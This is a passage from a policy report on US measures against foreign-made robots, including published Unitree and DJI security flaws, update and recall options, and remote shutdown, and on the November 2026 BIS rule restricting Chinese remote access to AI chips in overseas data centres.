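The government's case for the robot listing rests partly on published security research. That research shows that some popular models were very easy to attack, though Paganini notes that the FCC named no confirmed attack campaign against robots in use.

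The cloud tunnel in Unitree's robot dogs came to light in March 2025, after security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre examined the Go1's software. The tunnel was undocumented and let anyone with the right key take complete control of the dog. Wireless Estimator's *FCC adds foreign-made robots, power inverters to covered list* reports that it later turned up on networks at MIT, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Waterloo. Besides endangering the robot's surroundings, an intruder may be able to use such a tunnel to reach other computers on the same network.

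The same two researchers published the Bluetooth flaw known as UniPwn in September 2025. It affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids, which receive a Wi-Fi network's name and password over Bluetooth during setup. Every robot encrypted this exchange with the same keys, so a key extracted from one worked on all of them. The robots also passed the network name to the operating system without checking it. An attacker could enter a command in place of the name, and the robot would run it with full privileges. An infected robot could then find and infect others within Bluetooth range. According to IEEE RAS, the researchers first contacted Unitree in May and went public after the company stopped replying in July.

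According to Squire Patton Boggs, the determination cites a flaw that let a "remote actor" take over humanoids and spread the attack to others nearby. If the flaw is UniPwn, "remote" could mislead, because the first attacker has to be within Bluetooth range, typically some tens of metres. That limit does little to protect a robot on a public street but a good deal to protect one in a guarded building.

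*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, the 2025 study that found the G1 sending sensor data to outside servers, came from Alias Robotics, a robot security company with a commercial interest in the subject. The researchers analysed the files on a G1, watched its network connections while it ran and examined its encryption. They found that the robot sent data to the servers about every five minutes, and that it had some sophisticated defences, undermined by encryption keys that never change. They could not tell what anyone did with the data after it left the robot.

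The household robot flaw of early 2026 had a different cause. Sammy Azdoufal wrote a program to steer his DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a games controller. The program logged in to DJI's servers as his own robot would, and about 7,000 other robots in 24 countries also responded. The servers had checked that he was a genuine customer, but not which robots were his. DJI fixed this in February without owners having to do anything.

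### Deliberate access and poor security

UniPwn and the Romo flaw appear to be mistakes, as there is no sign that either company wanted strangers to have access to its robots. There is good evidence that the tunnel and the G1's data reports were deliberate, but much weaker evidence that their purpose was hostile. Remote access is a common support tool, and many American products also send usage data to their makers. If Unitree is right that hackers obtained the key to the tunnel, then the tunnel was also poorly secured.

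Whether the problem is a maker's mistake or the maker itself matters mainly for the remedy. A maker can fix a mistake with an update and normally wants to, but an update from the maker doesn't help if the maker is the threat. China's rules on software flaws make the distinction even less clear. They require companies to report a flaw to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of it, which may be well before a patch is ready. A Chinese maker that means no harm could therefore still give its government a list of ways into its products. The security agencies cited this law in their case against foreign robots.

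The ban as it stands would not have prevented any of the four problems, because all of them came to light before July 2026 in models that were already on sale somewhere. If the United States had refused new foreign robots from 2020, neither the Go1, which Unitree launched in 2021, nor the later models with the UniPwn flaw would have reached the American universities through ordinary sales. The present ban can keep out future models in the same way.

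If Unitree's next humanoid stored its keys in a more secure chip, American dealers would need an exemption to sell it, but they could keep selling the older, less secure model.

### Five ways to handle updates

Governments and owners have a wider choice than letting all updates through or stopping them:

| Option | What it secures | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Allow updates | Quick repair of flaws that outsiders could use | The maker can still change the robot |
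| Block updates | A lawful maker cannot change the robot's software | Known flaws stay open, and cloud commands continue |
| Require independent review | A second party may catch harmful code | Delay, expense and access to source code |
| Move keys and servers to a trusted party | The maker cannot install software or send commands alone | The maker must cooperate, and still writes the code |
| Run the robot offline | No control or data collection over the internet | Lost functions, and patching by hand |

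Independent reviewers would have to work quickly. Attackers can use a flaw like UniPwn the same day researchers publish it, so a review of several weeks would leave every robot vulnerable in the meantime. The reviewers would also need the source code, and would have to build the software themselves to check that it matched the file the robot receives.

The signed software inventory that the FCC has proposed would be a much smaller burden. The agency estimates the cost at under $5,000 for each existing program and almost nothing for new software, because free tools can generate the list. A parallel list of hardware might cost up to $10,000 per device. Makers would have to report changes within 30 days. The lists would help the FCC find robots that contain a component with a known flaw. They would not stop a harmful update, since the report could arrive a month after the robots had installed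 it, and a program's name doesn't show what it does.

A trusted party, such as an American company without ties to the maker, could hold the signing key and run the servers. For robots already in use, the maker would have to send one last update replacing the public key in each robot, though some robots may store the key where no update can change it. The arrangement would protect against sudden sabotage, but the trusted party would need to do at least some review, since otherwise it would do little more than pass along whatever the maker sent. It could also keep the servers running if the maker went bankrupt or stopped cooperating. The cost per robot would be low for a fleet of a hundred thousand but prohibitive for a few dozen research robots. Neither the waiver nor the FCC's proposal to make it permanent requires such an arrangement, although applicants for conditional approval must name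 the entities responsible for software updates.

Owners can take a robot offline without anyone's permission. This is probably the minimum for a robot in a sensitive laboratory, but households will not do it for a vacuum cleaner. The UniPwn attack works over Bluetooth without an internet connection, so the owner must also disable Bluetooth, preferably by removing the radio. Some robots lose voice control, maps or fleet management without the cloud. Owners also have to install patches by hand, from a file that the maker may not provide.

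For most robots now in use, allowing updates seems the least bad choice. Outsiders exploiting known flaws, which updates can fix, are a more common danger than abuse by the maker, and a ban on updates would not end the maker's access through the cloud. But where a single hostile command could do grave harm, it is worth keeping the robot offline or using a different one.

### If the waiver lapses

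The FCC has proposed making the waiver permanent for all equipment authorized before it joined the list. It argues that minor updates to reduce harm are not applications for authorization, so the Secure Equipment Act does not forbid them. It has asked whether a permanent waiver would have security drawbacks and whether it should exclude equipment from named companies. The comment period ended on 21 September 2026, according to Lerman Senter's *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules* (2026), and the *Covered List Roundup* reports that the rules were still pending in late October.

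If the FCC neither adopts them nor extends the waiver, then from 1 January 2029 the maker of an approved robot could no longer lawfully send it security patches, although the robot would still work and its owner could lawfully keep using it. The robot would still accept any file with a valid signature, so the ban's effect would depend on whether the maker obeyed. The FCC could act against the maker's authorization or an American importer more easily than against engineers in Hangzhou.

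Flaws that researchers found after that date would then go unfixed. A new version of a phone's operating system might break the app that controls the robot, and the digital certificates that the robot uses to recognise its maker's server could expire. The maker could still change its own cloud service, which would change some of the robot's behaviour, because the FCC's rule concerns changes to the device. Dealers could also keep selling approved models, which would have flaws that the maker knew about but was not allowed to fix.

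Squire Patton Boggs advises owners of long-lived equipment to plan for this now. A hospital that buys an approved delivery robot in December 2026 and expects to use it for seven years can count on lawful updates for only a little over two years.

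## Recalling or disabling devices already in use

A government that thinks an approved robot is too dangerous to leave in use can try to stop its sale, take it back or switch it off. In the United States no single body can do all of this:

| Measure | Who holds the power | Use so far | Effect on a device someone already owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse new approvals | FCC, after a finding by security agencies | Robots, July 2026 | None |
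| Stop imports and sales of approved models | FCC | Huawei, Hikvision and other early listings, June 2026 | Replacements become hard to get |
| Revoke an authorization | FCC, usually after a slow procedure | Not in the FCC's 2022 or June 2026 bans | Using it may become unlawful |
| Order a recall | Consumer, vehicle and medical device regulators | Common for injury risks, rare for hacking | The owner can get a repair, replacement or refund |
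| Pay for replacement | Congress funds it, the FCC runs it | Huawei and ZTE network equipment | The owner removes it |
| Disable it remotely | Usually the maker | Several cases abroad and at home | It stops working |

The robot listing uses only the first of these. Kirkland's *Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Certain Foreign-Produced Power Inverters*, a law firm's summary, confirms that models authorized before 28 July 2026 stay on sale. The number of foreign robots in American buildings can therefore keep growing as long as makers produce those models.

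### Stopping sales of approved models

The FCC could close that gap without new legislation. Since late 2025 it has been able to limit an old authorization, which bans importing and marketing the model without revoking the authorization. Two of its offices must first publish a notice identifying the devices, take comments for at least 30 days and decide whether a ban serves the public interest. They must give particular weight to the security agencies' finding, which makes it hard for objectors to win.

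The FCC used the procedure in June 2026. According to its *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026), the ban applies to equipment that was added to the Covered List in 2024 or earlier and authorized before the FCC's 2022 rules. Most of this is telecommunications and video equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera. The FCC accepted the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' argument that the older models are often functionally identical to the newer ones the FCC refuses to approve. The Unitree G1 and its successor will probably also be functionally identical.

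Most of the objections came from small dealers. One had $500,000 of Hikvision inventory, and another earned all its revenue from the brand. The FCC decided that such losses did not outweigh the security risk. It also refused to exempt spare parts and replacements for existing devices, because it thought an exemption would "defeat the entire purpose" of the ban. Owners may keep their existing devices but will find them harder to maintain.

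The ban covers Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera equipment only for certain uses, so a dealer may still sell an approved Hikvision camera to a restaurant but not to a police station. After a court threw out the previous definition of "critical infrastructure", the FCC suspended the part of the ban about surveillance of such infrastructure until it had a valid definition. The July order supplied one, so the suspension should have ended when the new definition took effect.

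The FCC wanted the ban to start quickly because a delay would encourage importers to flood the market. But it published its proposal on 27 March and decided on 26 June, so importers had three months' warning. A proposal to stop sales of approved robots would give dealers the same reason to stock up.

On 21 July 2026, a week before the robot listing, the FCC proposed to stop imports and sales of approved foreign-produced "military-grade" drones and their critical components. The law firm Pillsbury sees this as a sign that the agency is willing to revisit old approvals as security concerns change. The June ban did not cover products added to the list in 2025 or 2026, including drones, so the proposal would extend the procedure to products listed because of where they were made. If it succeeds, the FCC could do the same to approved robots. Hikvision's challenge to the FCC's power to limit old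 authorizations was still before a federal appeals court when the June ban came out.

### Revoking an authorization

Revocation is more serious because it could affect people who already own the device. The Communications Act forbids using non-compliant radio devices as well as selling them. In June the FCC assured consumers that they could keep using equipment that they had bought legally and that "maintains an existing equipment authorization". If the FCC revoked a robot's authorization, the robot would no longer meet the second condition, and its owner would presumably be breaking the law by using it.

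The FCC must currently revoke an equipment authorization in generally the same way it revokes a radio station licence, with a hearing unless the holder waives it. It can act faster if the applicant lied. In July the FCC proposed a simpler procedure, with written notice and a chance to comply, and suggested that listed equipment might justify moving faster still. If the Department of War ended a conditional approval because the company had broken its terms or misled the government, the revocation process would start automatically. The FCC also raised the idea of authorizations that expire after a fixed term, which would spare it from revoking them one by one.

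Even with a faster procedure, revoking an authorization would be hard to enforce against devices already in use. The FCC's database lists authorized models but not their owners, and a robot keeps working after its authorization is revoked. A hospital or university would probably stop using the robot once its lawyers learned of the revocation, but most households would never hear about it.

### Blocking sales online

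The FCC first acted under its ban on parts from named companies on 22 October 2026, nine days after the ban took effect. The action concerned a wireless video transmitter and a dashboard camera containing chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon (Smalley, 2026, *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*). Tom's Hardware's *FCC issues first bans under new chip-level rule* identifies the chip as the Hi3516CV610, which combines an ordinary processor with video encoding, network connections and a small AI processor. HiSilicon advertises the chip's built-in face detection.

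The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, called the products potential spyware. The reports mention no evidence that either product had sent anything to Huawei. The rule doesn't require such evidence because the chip's origin is enough. The action keeps the products off the American market but doesn't require anyone to hand over a unit they already have.

Finding other such products is largely a job for online shops, which sell most consumer electronics. In its July order, the FCC decided that a marketplace that lists another seller's product is offering it for sale, even if it never owns the product. If the product has no valid authorization, the marketplace can be liable even if it didn't know. The FCC says it is unlikely to pursue a marketplace that takes reasonable care and makes an isolated mistake.

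Marketplaces must also start displaying the FCC ID, the code that identifies a certified device. Lerman Senter expects this duty to begin six or nine months after the other changes were announced, depending on the type of marketplace, so probably in the first half of 2027. If the marketplace owns or handles the product, the code must be valid and belong to that product. If the seller ships directly to the buyer, the marketplace only has to check that the code exists in the FCC's database and require the seller to certify that it is accurate.

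This difference could matter for robots. An approved G1 and an unapproved successor might look almost the same in a photograph, and a dishonest seller could put the G1's code on both listings. The marketplace would still have met its duty, as long as it never physically handled the robots.

Several kinds of listing need no code at all:

- used devices
- listings from before the duty begins, until someone changes the description, pictures or seller details
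- products that the maker has tested and declared compliant itself, without certification
- products from small sellers, unless the marketplace owns or handles them

The last exemption works badly for expensive machines. The FCC borrowed its definition of a small seller from a consumer law, under which a seller is large only if it makes at least 200 sales of new consumer products and takes in at least $5,000 within a year. A dealer that sold 150 humanoid robots for $20,000 each would take in $3 million and still count as small.

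Retailers told the FCC that they could not check millions of products. The agency replied that they evidently could, because they had already removed three million illegal listings in six months under a voluntary scheme. That isn't quite convincing, because removing listings for a banned Huawei watch is easier than verifying every radio device on a website. The scheme does show that pressure on a few large companies can work quickly. *US retailers pull Chinese electronics* (2025), a Reuters story in the Express Tribune, reported that retailers had removed several million listings by October 2025, including listings for security cameras and smart watches. But none of this affects the cameras and watches that people had already bought.

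### Whether recall law covers a security risk

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can order a company to repair, replace or refund a consumer product that presents a "substantial product hazard". Broadly, this means a defect or a breach of a safety rule that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. The agency must hold a hearing before imposing an order on a company that resists, so it negotiates most recalls.

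A robot's security flaw could qualify if it led to physical harm. For example, if an attacker could use UniPwn, the Bluetooth flaw in several Unitree models, to make a humanoid strike someone, the CPSC would have a reasonable case that the robot was defective. A robot vacuum that sends a map of the house to a foreign server causes no physical injury, and when the CPSC held a hearing on connected devices in 2018, it excluded personal data security and privacy from the hazards it would address.

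Recall law is even less suited to dependence on a foreign supplier, since the possibility that a maker will withhold spare parts is not a defect in the robot. Recall law therefore covers only part of the two risks behind the robot listing: some of the cybersecurity risk and none of the supply chain risk.

It also covers only some robots. A household vacuum or mower is a consumer product, but a machine sold only to warehouses generally isn't. Cars and medical devices have their own regulators with separate recall powers. The best precedent for a security recall is from 2015, when Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles for a software update after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it.

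If the maker is the threat, an update won't fix the problem, and the CPSC would have to insist on refunds, probably from an American importer that may not have the money. Owners don't have to respond to a recall, and many will keep a cheap cleaning robot that still works.

### The price of removing Huawei and ZTE

The United States has once tried to remove a whole class of foreign equipment already in use. Small telephone and internet companies had built networks with cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment, and Congress decided to pay them to replace it. The programme, known as "rip and replace", began with too little money.

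Congress provided $1.9 billion in December 2020, but the companies' approved cost estimates came to $4.98 billion, which left a shortfall of $3.08 billion. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* reports that the FCC could at first cover only about 39.5% of approved costs. Congress did not let it borrow the rest until December 2024. An auction of radio spectrum in June 2026 raised $3.572 billion, and the FCC repaid the loan in September.

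The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), sent to Congress on 15 June, gives the latest progress figures. Companies with up to two million customers had certified that the work was finished on 53 of 126 projects, or 42%, but had completed all the closing paperwork on only 12. By the end of May the FCC had approved claims for about $1.49 billion, 30% of the estimated total. Most companies that had not finished by the 8 May deadline got more time. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026) cites supply and permit delays.

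Only 13 projects were complete in December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). So the number quadrupled in six months, after years of slow progress. Full funding in 2025 was probably the main reason, though the approaching deadline must also have prompted some companies to send in their certificates. One large applicant, Level 3, is still short of money because it received less than 30% of its approved estimate. It has until May 2027.

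Robots would be easier to replace than telephone equipment in some ways, because removing them wouldn't interrupt anyone's phone service or require crews to climb towers in winter. But a telephone company knows where its equipment is, whereas the government has no list of robot owners and would have to rely on them to come forward. The cost could also be high for such small machines. If the government paid $400 each for ten million vacuums, it would spend $4 billion, or four fifths of the Huawei and ZTE estimate. These figures for price and quantity are invented but not unreasonable. Some of the owners would use the money to buy another approved foreign model unless the FCC had stopped those sales first.

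A programme for humanoids and robot dogs in sensitive places would be much cheaper, since there are far fewer of them, and would remove more of the danger per dollar.

### Who can switch a device off

Disabling devices remotely normally requires the maker's cooperation, because the maker controls the signing key and the command server, and the FCC has neither. The FCC could order an American maker to send a shutdown command and punish it for refusing, but a company in Hangzhou might ignore the order, and its own government might forbid it to comply.

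The American government has come close to remote disabling in other ways. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned sales of Kaspersky's anti-virus software and told the company to stop sending updates to American customers by 29 September. Shortly before that date, Kaspersky used its own access to many customers' computers to replace its program with another company's product, which surprised some of them. The FBI has acted more directly, with warrants. In an operation that it announced in January 2024, it deleted malware that Chinese hackers had put on hundreds of American routers, and left the routers working.

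There are better-known examples of makers or dealers with the power to stop a machine.

In November 2024, owners of solar inverters from the Chinese company Deye, in the United States and some other countries, found that the devices had stopped working and displayed a message that they were not allowed there. Reuters could not establish how many had stopped. The shutdown apparently arose from a commercial dispute. Deye had given a Texas company, Sol-Ark, the right to sell its inverters in the United States, and the affected units had arrived by other routes. Deye said an automatic authorization check had stopped them, not a person sending a command. The case is good evidence that a maker's software can stop equipment in American homes, but not that a government was involved or that the grid suffered.

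The agencies behind the July 2026 listings warned in their finding on inverters, which the FCC (2026) quotes, that foreign firms could "turn off the inverters" through their remote connections.

In 2025, Ruter, Oslo's public transport operator, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and an older one from the Dutch maker VDL inside a mountain, where outside signals could not interfere. Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults, and this access extended to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable, but found no sign that anyone had misused this access. It also found that the Yutong bus's cameras were not connected to the internet, and that removing the SIM card would cut off the maker's access. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the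 air.

**John Deere machinery, 2022.** Russian troops took 27 farm machines, worth almost $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. A local businessman told CNN that some ended up in Chechnya, more than 700 miles away, where the thieves could not start them because someone had locked them remotely. The lock helped the rightful owner but did not bring the machines back. The businessman said the thieves were looking for a way to bypass the lock. Even if they failed, they could still sell the parts.

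The function used in Ukraine was technically similar to the one that stopped the Deye inverters. People approve of one and not the other because of who used it and against whom, which a machine cannot judge.

### A compulsory off switch

A government could require a disabling function as a condition of sale, so that it could at least stop dangerous robots in an emergency. The maker or importer would have to build the function, prove that it worked and use it when told to.

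Somebody would have to hold the key for disabling the robots. If the maker holds it, the law guarantees a foreign company the power that the security agencies fear. An importer is easier to reach, but it may be a five-person firm that closes before the robots wear out. A regulator would need staff on call at all hours and would have to protect the key very well, since the key would control machines from dozens of makers. The owner has the best claim to the key, but a hostile or careless owner could refuse to use it.

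Requiring two signatures to shut down a robot, for example from the importer and a federal agency, would help prevent misuse, because a thief with only one key could not trigger the shutdown. The maker should not hold a key, because it could then block a shutdown that the government wanted. But the maker still writes the software that carries out the command, and hostile firmware could ignore the command or make the robot appear to be off. A reliable switch would therefore need its own small circuit, separate from the robot's main computer, that could cut power to the motors or the radio. An independent laboratory would have to check the circuit.

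Today an attacker has to find a different flaw for each maker's robots. A standard shutdown switch would give attackers one target for the whole country, and if they broke in, they could stop every delivery, warehouse and hospital robot at once. Separate keys for each robot would make this harder, as would a limit on how many robots could shut down in an hour. But the limit would also slow the government down in a real emergency.

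The switch would also need a network connection, so it would not work on a robot whose owner had taken it offline. A robot could instead be designed to stop unless it receives a new permission every month, for example. This would work on offline robots, but it would also stop every robot if the server failed or the company behind it went bankrupt.

Stopping a robot can be dangerous. A vacuum cleaner can stop anywhere, but a humanoid that loses power to its legs falls over, perhaps onto a child, and a robot that is helping to lift a patient may drop them. Engineers distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing a machine to a controlled stop first. A robot that works near people would need a controlled stop. It should put down what it is carrying, move out of the way, sit or lie down, and only then lock itself. A person nearby should be able to postpone the lock long enough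 to finish something urgent.

All these precautions take time and depend on software that still works as intended. They suit the recall of a robot that is faulty but not compromised. If an attacker has already taken control, the people in the room need to cut the power at once, and a physical emergency stop button does that better than a remote command from the US government. AI chips are a somewhat different case, since stopping a chip in a rack doesn't risk a machine falling on someone.

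For most robots, a compulsory remote off switch would probably create more risk than it removed. It would be better to require a physical switch that disconnects the radio. Every owner could then shut out the maker while the machine kept working, as Ruter could with the SIM card, and nobody could operate the switch from abroad. Owners of large fleets in public places may have good reason to want a remote stop as well, but they can control it themselves.

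## Restricting rented access to chips in foreign data centres

A data centre that rents out AI chips can cut off a customer at any moment by closing the account, without a special switch in the hardware or help from the chip's maker. Until November 2026, US law rarely gave a foreign data centre a reason to cut off a Chinese customer. Chinese companies could not buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence, but they could lawfully rent thousands of them in Malaysia, because renting was not an export.

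### Why renting was not an export

Export rules developed to cover things that move between countries. A company exports a chip by sending it abroad, and exports software by letting someone abroad have the code. A customer who rents computing power receives neither the chip nor any code. They send data and a program over the network, a chip in the operator's building does the calculations, and the results come back.

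BIS set out this reasoning in January 2009 in an advisory opinion, a written answer about how it interprets its own rules. It concluded that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took much the same view of hosted software. An American company could let foreigners use software on its server as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

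The opinions did little harm when BIS wrote them, since the controls on AI chips were still years away. Those controls made the difference between buying and renting hard to defend. From November 2023 an exporter needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even for delivery outside China, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not freely buy chips for its own data centre in Johor, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company and train the same AI model.

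In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, described Chinese customers reserving computing power in South-East Asia on contracts of five to seven years. It pointed out that such rentals were legal, even in data centres inside the United States.

### How Washington tried to close the gap

In January 2025, the Biden administration made an early attempt to restrict rented access with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries, and controlled the weights of some AI models. Its direct restrictions on cloud access were modest, and it would have limited rentals mainly by limiting how many chips foreign data centres could get. In May 2025, after protests from industry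 and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so its effectiveness was never tested.

In a policy statement issued with that announcement, BIS warned that a licence might be necessary if an exporter knew both that a cloud provider would use the chips to train a model for a Chinese company and that the model would serve a weapons programme or military intelligence. An exporter can seldom know what someone will do with a model that doesn't exist yet, so the statement did not affect ordinary commercial training.

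Congress has tried to extend export controls to cloud computing through the Remote Access Security Act. The House passed one version in 2024, which went no further, and another on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to *Remote Access Security Act*, a post by the data centre contractor Introl. The bill was still not law on 4 December, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, listed it among upcoming legislation.

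Three days after the House vote, BIS published the policy that made some H200 sales to China possible. The text in the Federal Register (2026) kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies that wanted to install such chips in other countries. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s in China than abroad, even though the control was meant to keep computing power out of China. The notice also required applicants to screen the remote users of their chips and list those in China.

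On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that the 2023 requirement about Chinese-owned buyers still applied. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement to a different part of the regulations, and some companies wondered whether it had lapsed along with the rule. The guidance did not address renting. Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reported that Beijing objected but lawyers regarded the document as more of a clarification than a new curb.

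A Chinese model apparently changed the politics of remote access. By August a US agency was mapping how Chinese firms legally rented Nvidia chips, after the release of Kimi K3 by the Beijing laboratory Moonshot drew attention to the practice, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. In November a scandal broke over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. BIS filed its remote access rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later.

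BIS stated in a press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The document containing the rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, and requires licences for chips going to five more countries.

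### How section 744.24 works

News summaries tend to describe the rule as treating remote access as an export. It doesn't quite do that. BIS has not withdrawn its opinion that computing is a service, and Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old position without entirely overturning it. The new section 744.24 of the export regulations still controls the movement of chips, but makes the need for a licence depend on who will use them over a network. A supplier can work through it in this order:

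1. Check the goods. The section covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology, anywhere in the world. It leaves out high-bandwidth memory sold separately. A foreign-made product with only a little American content often escapes US export rules, but that allowance does not apply here.
2. Ask what the supplier knows. A licence is necessary if the supplier has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the goods will go into a data centre serving the customers described in the next step. Under the regulations this includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer it when someone deliberately avoids the facts.
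3. Find the customer's home. The section applies if the customer has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. That group includes China, with Hong Kong.
4. Add up the computing power. The customer's access must exceed 12,000,000 TPP, either at one data centre or across several linked ones.
5. If all of this is true, apply for a licence. BIS decides case by case.

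The nationality test ignores where the customer sits. A Shenzhen company's office in Frankfurt counts as Chinese.

The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. So a server maker cannot protect itself by not asking questions. If it asks and checks but is told a convincing lie, it probably lacks knowledge and so has not broken the rule.

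Suppose a company in Osaka orders 20 of Nvidia's GB200 racks, at 2.88 million TPP each, and has agreed to rent ten of them to a firm in Shanghai. Those ten racks total 28.8 million TPP. If the server maker knows about the agreement, it needs a licence before it ships them. It may also need one for the other ten, because the control covers chips for use in a data centre of this kind, regardless of who uses them. This may be why Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest.

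If the Shanghai firm rents only four racks, its total is 11.52 million TPP, which is below the threshold, and nobody needs a licence on this ground. Six months later it asks for a fifth rack, which would put it over. The racks don't move, but the export regulations count a change of end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer. The Osaka company must now apply for a licence itself, even if it took no part in the original export.

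**Existing services.** A data centre that was already providing this much computing to Chinese customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Because the threat is to the operator's future purchases, it should work well on a company that plans to buy new chips every year, and less well on one content to rent out its old chips until they wear out.

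**Recommender systems.** BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos each user sees, because it thinks they do not pose the same threat. But they run on the same chips as language models, and large Chinese internet companies such as ByteDance build both. A company could rent 10,000 chips to recommend videos and train a language model on them at night. The data centre operator knows from its bills how many chips the customer has, but it normally cannot see what the customer runs on them, although patterns of power use and network traffic give some clues. An operator would need inspection rights that cloud customers rarely grant to rely on the exception with confidence.

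### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

An Nvidia H100, the chip that many laboratories used for training in 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives 15,832 TPP per chip, so a Chinese customer can rent up to 757 H100s at one data centre without exceeding the limit of 12,000,000 TPP.

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that it used 2.788 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024. Its chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips but the same 8-bit speed. At that rate, 757 chips would do the job in about 153 days:

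2,788,000 ÷ (757 × 24) ≈ 153

DeepSeek trained its model on 2,048 chips in just under two months. A customer below the threshold could therefore train a model like the one that alarmed American investors in January 2025, but it would take five months.

For newer hardware the count comes out differently. By Nvidia's published figures, each chip in a GB200 rack has 40,000 TPP and each chip in the later GB300 rack has 60,000:

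| Hardware | TPP per unit | Most a customer can rent under the line | Days to match V3's training in 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 15,832 | 757 chips | 153 |
| GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,880,000 | 4 racks (288 chips) | 160 |
| GB300 rack (72 chips) | 4,320,000 | 2 racks (144 chips) | 319 |

The GB300, in the last row, is the newest of the three chips, but a customer who trains in 8-bit arithmetic gets less out of the same allowance with it. TPP uses whichever type of arithmetic gives the highest score. For the GB300 that is 4-bit arithmetic, which suits running finished models, while its 8-bit speed is about the same as the GB200's. A customer who manages to train in 4-bit arithmetic gets more out of the allowance, and laboratories are working on 4-bit training.

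The comparison with V3 is rough and errs in both directions. DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training run, not the experiments before it. V3 is also two years old, and a laboratory that wants to compete in late 2026 needs far more computing power than V3 took, plus chips to serve its users. On the other hand, better methods have reduced the computing power needed to reach V3's level. The calculation also assumes that the rented chips work as efficiently as DeepSeek's did.

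A more basic weakness of the measure is that the TPP threshold limits how fast a customer's chips can compute, but not how long the customer may use them. A customer who keeps 757 H100s busy for a year gets 6.6 million chip-hours, enough to train V3 more than twice. A limit on total computing would fit the purpose better, but an exporter has to know whether it needs a licence when it ships the chips, and it cannot know then how long a customer will keep renting them.

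It is also not entirely clear whose access counts towards the total. BIS's summary refers to computing for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If the limit applies to each customer separately, a data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of five unrelated Chinese firms without a licence. If the operator has to add its customers together, renting that many to just two of them would exceed the limit. Morrison Foerster considers the counting method a key issue for public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027.

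### The dispute over past deployments

The rule also includes claims about deals that companies made before it existed. Morrison Foerster calls these claims about the legal status of earlier data centres "significant but contestable".

The difficulty probably comes from the 2023 requirement on Chinese-owned buyers, which BIS now describes as covering chips exported "for" companies headquartered in China. If a Malaysian operator bought 5,000 chips because a Chinese tenant had already agreed to rent all of them, one could argue that the operator bought them for the tenant and that the exporter therefore needed a licence. The argument has some force where the tenant chose the hardware and committed to renting it for most of its useful life, since the operator then did little more than provide the building.

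But companies had two published opinions that cloud computing was outside the regulations, and BIS let the practice grow for years. If the old law already covered these deals, much of the new section would be unnecessary. Even the rule's supporters talk as if the deals had been legal. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, praised the rule for closing loopholes that China had been exploiting "for years".

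The question matters to exporters because BIS can punish past violations. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* noted that the May 2026 guidance specifically pointed companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations, which may mean that BIS expects them to review old sales. A company that reports itself usually gets a lighter penalty, but it has to describe as a possible violation something its lawyers may have approved at the time.

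### Ways round the rule

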